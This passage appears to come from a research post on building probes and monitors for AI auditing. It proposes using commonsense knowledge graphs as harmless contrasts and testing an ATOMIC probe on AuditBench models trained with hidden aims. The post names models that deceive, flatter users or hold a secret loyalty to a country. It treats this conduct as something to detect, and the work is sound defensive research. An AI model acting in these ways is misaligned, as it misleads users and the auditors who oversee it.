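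Third, the graphs can supply harmless contrasts for training probes. A probe trained to detect wrongdoing using only crimes and neutral sentences may just detect unpleasantness. Adding rude but harmless acts from Social Chemistry, such as running a blender at 5am, would force it to make a finer distinction. A monitor for desperation also needs harmless examples. One of Sofroniew and colleagues' test prompts came from an unemployed user with an eviction notice, who was desperate for innocent reasons.

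Auditors can't yet use the graphs to determine what a model intends, whether it is deceiving someone or how dangerous it is. Better labels of human motives wouldn't be enough, because auditors also need examples in which the model's own aim is known. *AuditBench* has such examples, but the models' aims come from deliberate training and may differ from aims that arise by accident.

It would therefore be a good place to try an ATOMIC probe. Researchers could give the AI investigator the probe and see whether the investigator succeeds in more than 35.5% of runs. They should compare the results with those from an equally large probe trained on shuffled labels, in case any extra tool changes how the investigator works. The ATOMIC probe might help expose flattery, which depends on how the user will feel, but it seems less likely to reveal a secret loyalty to a country.
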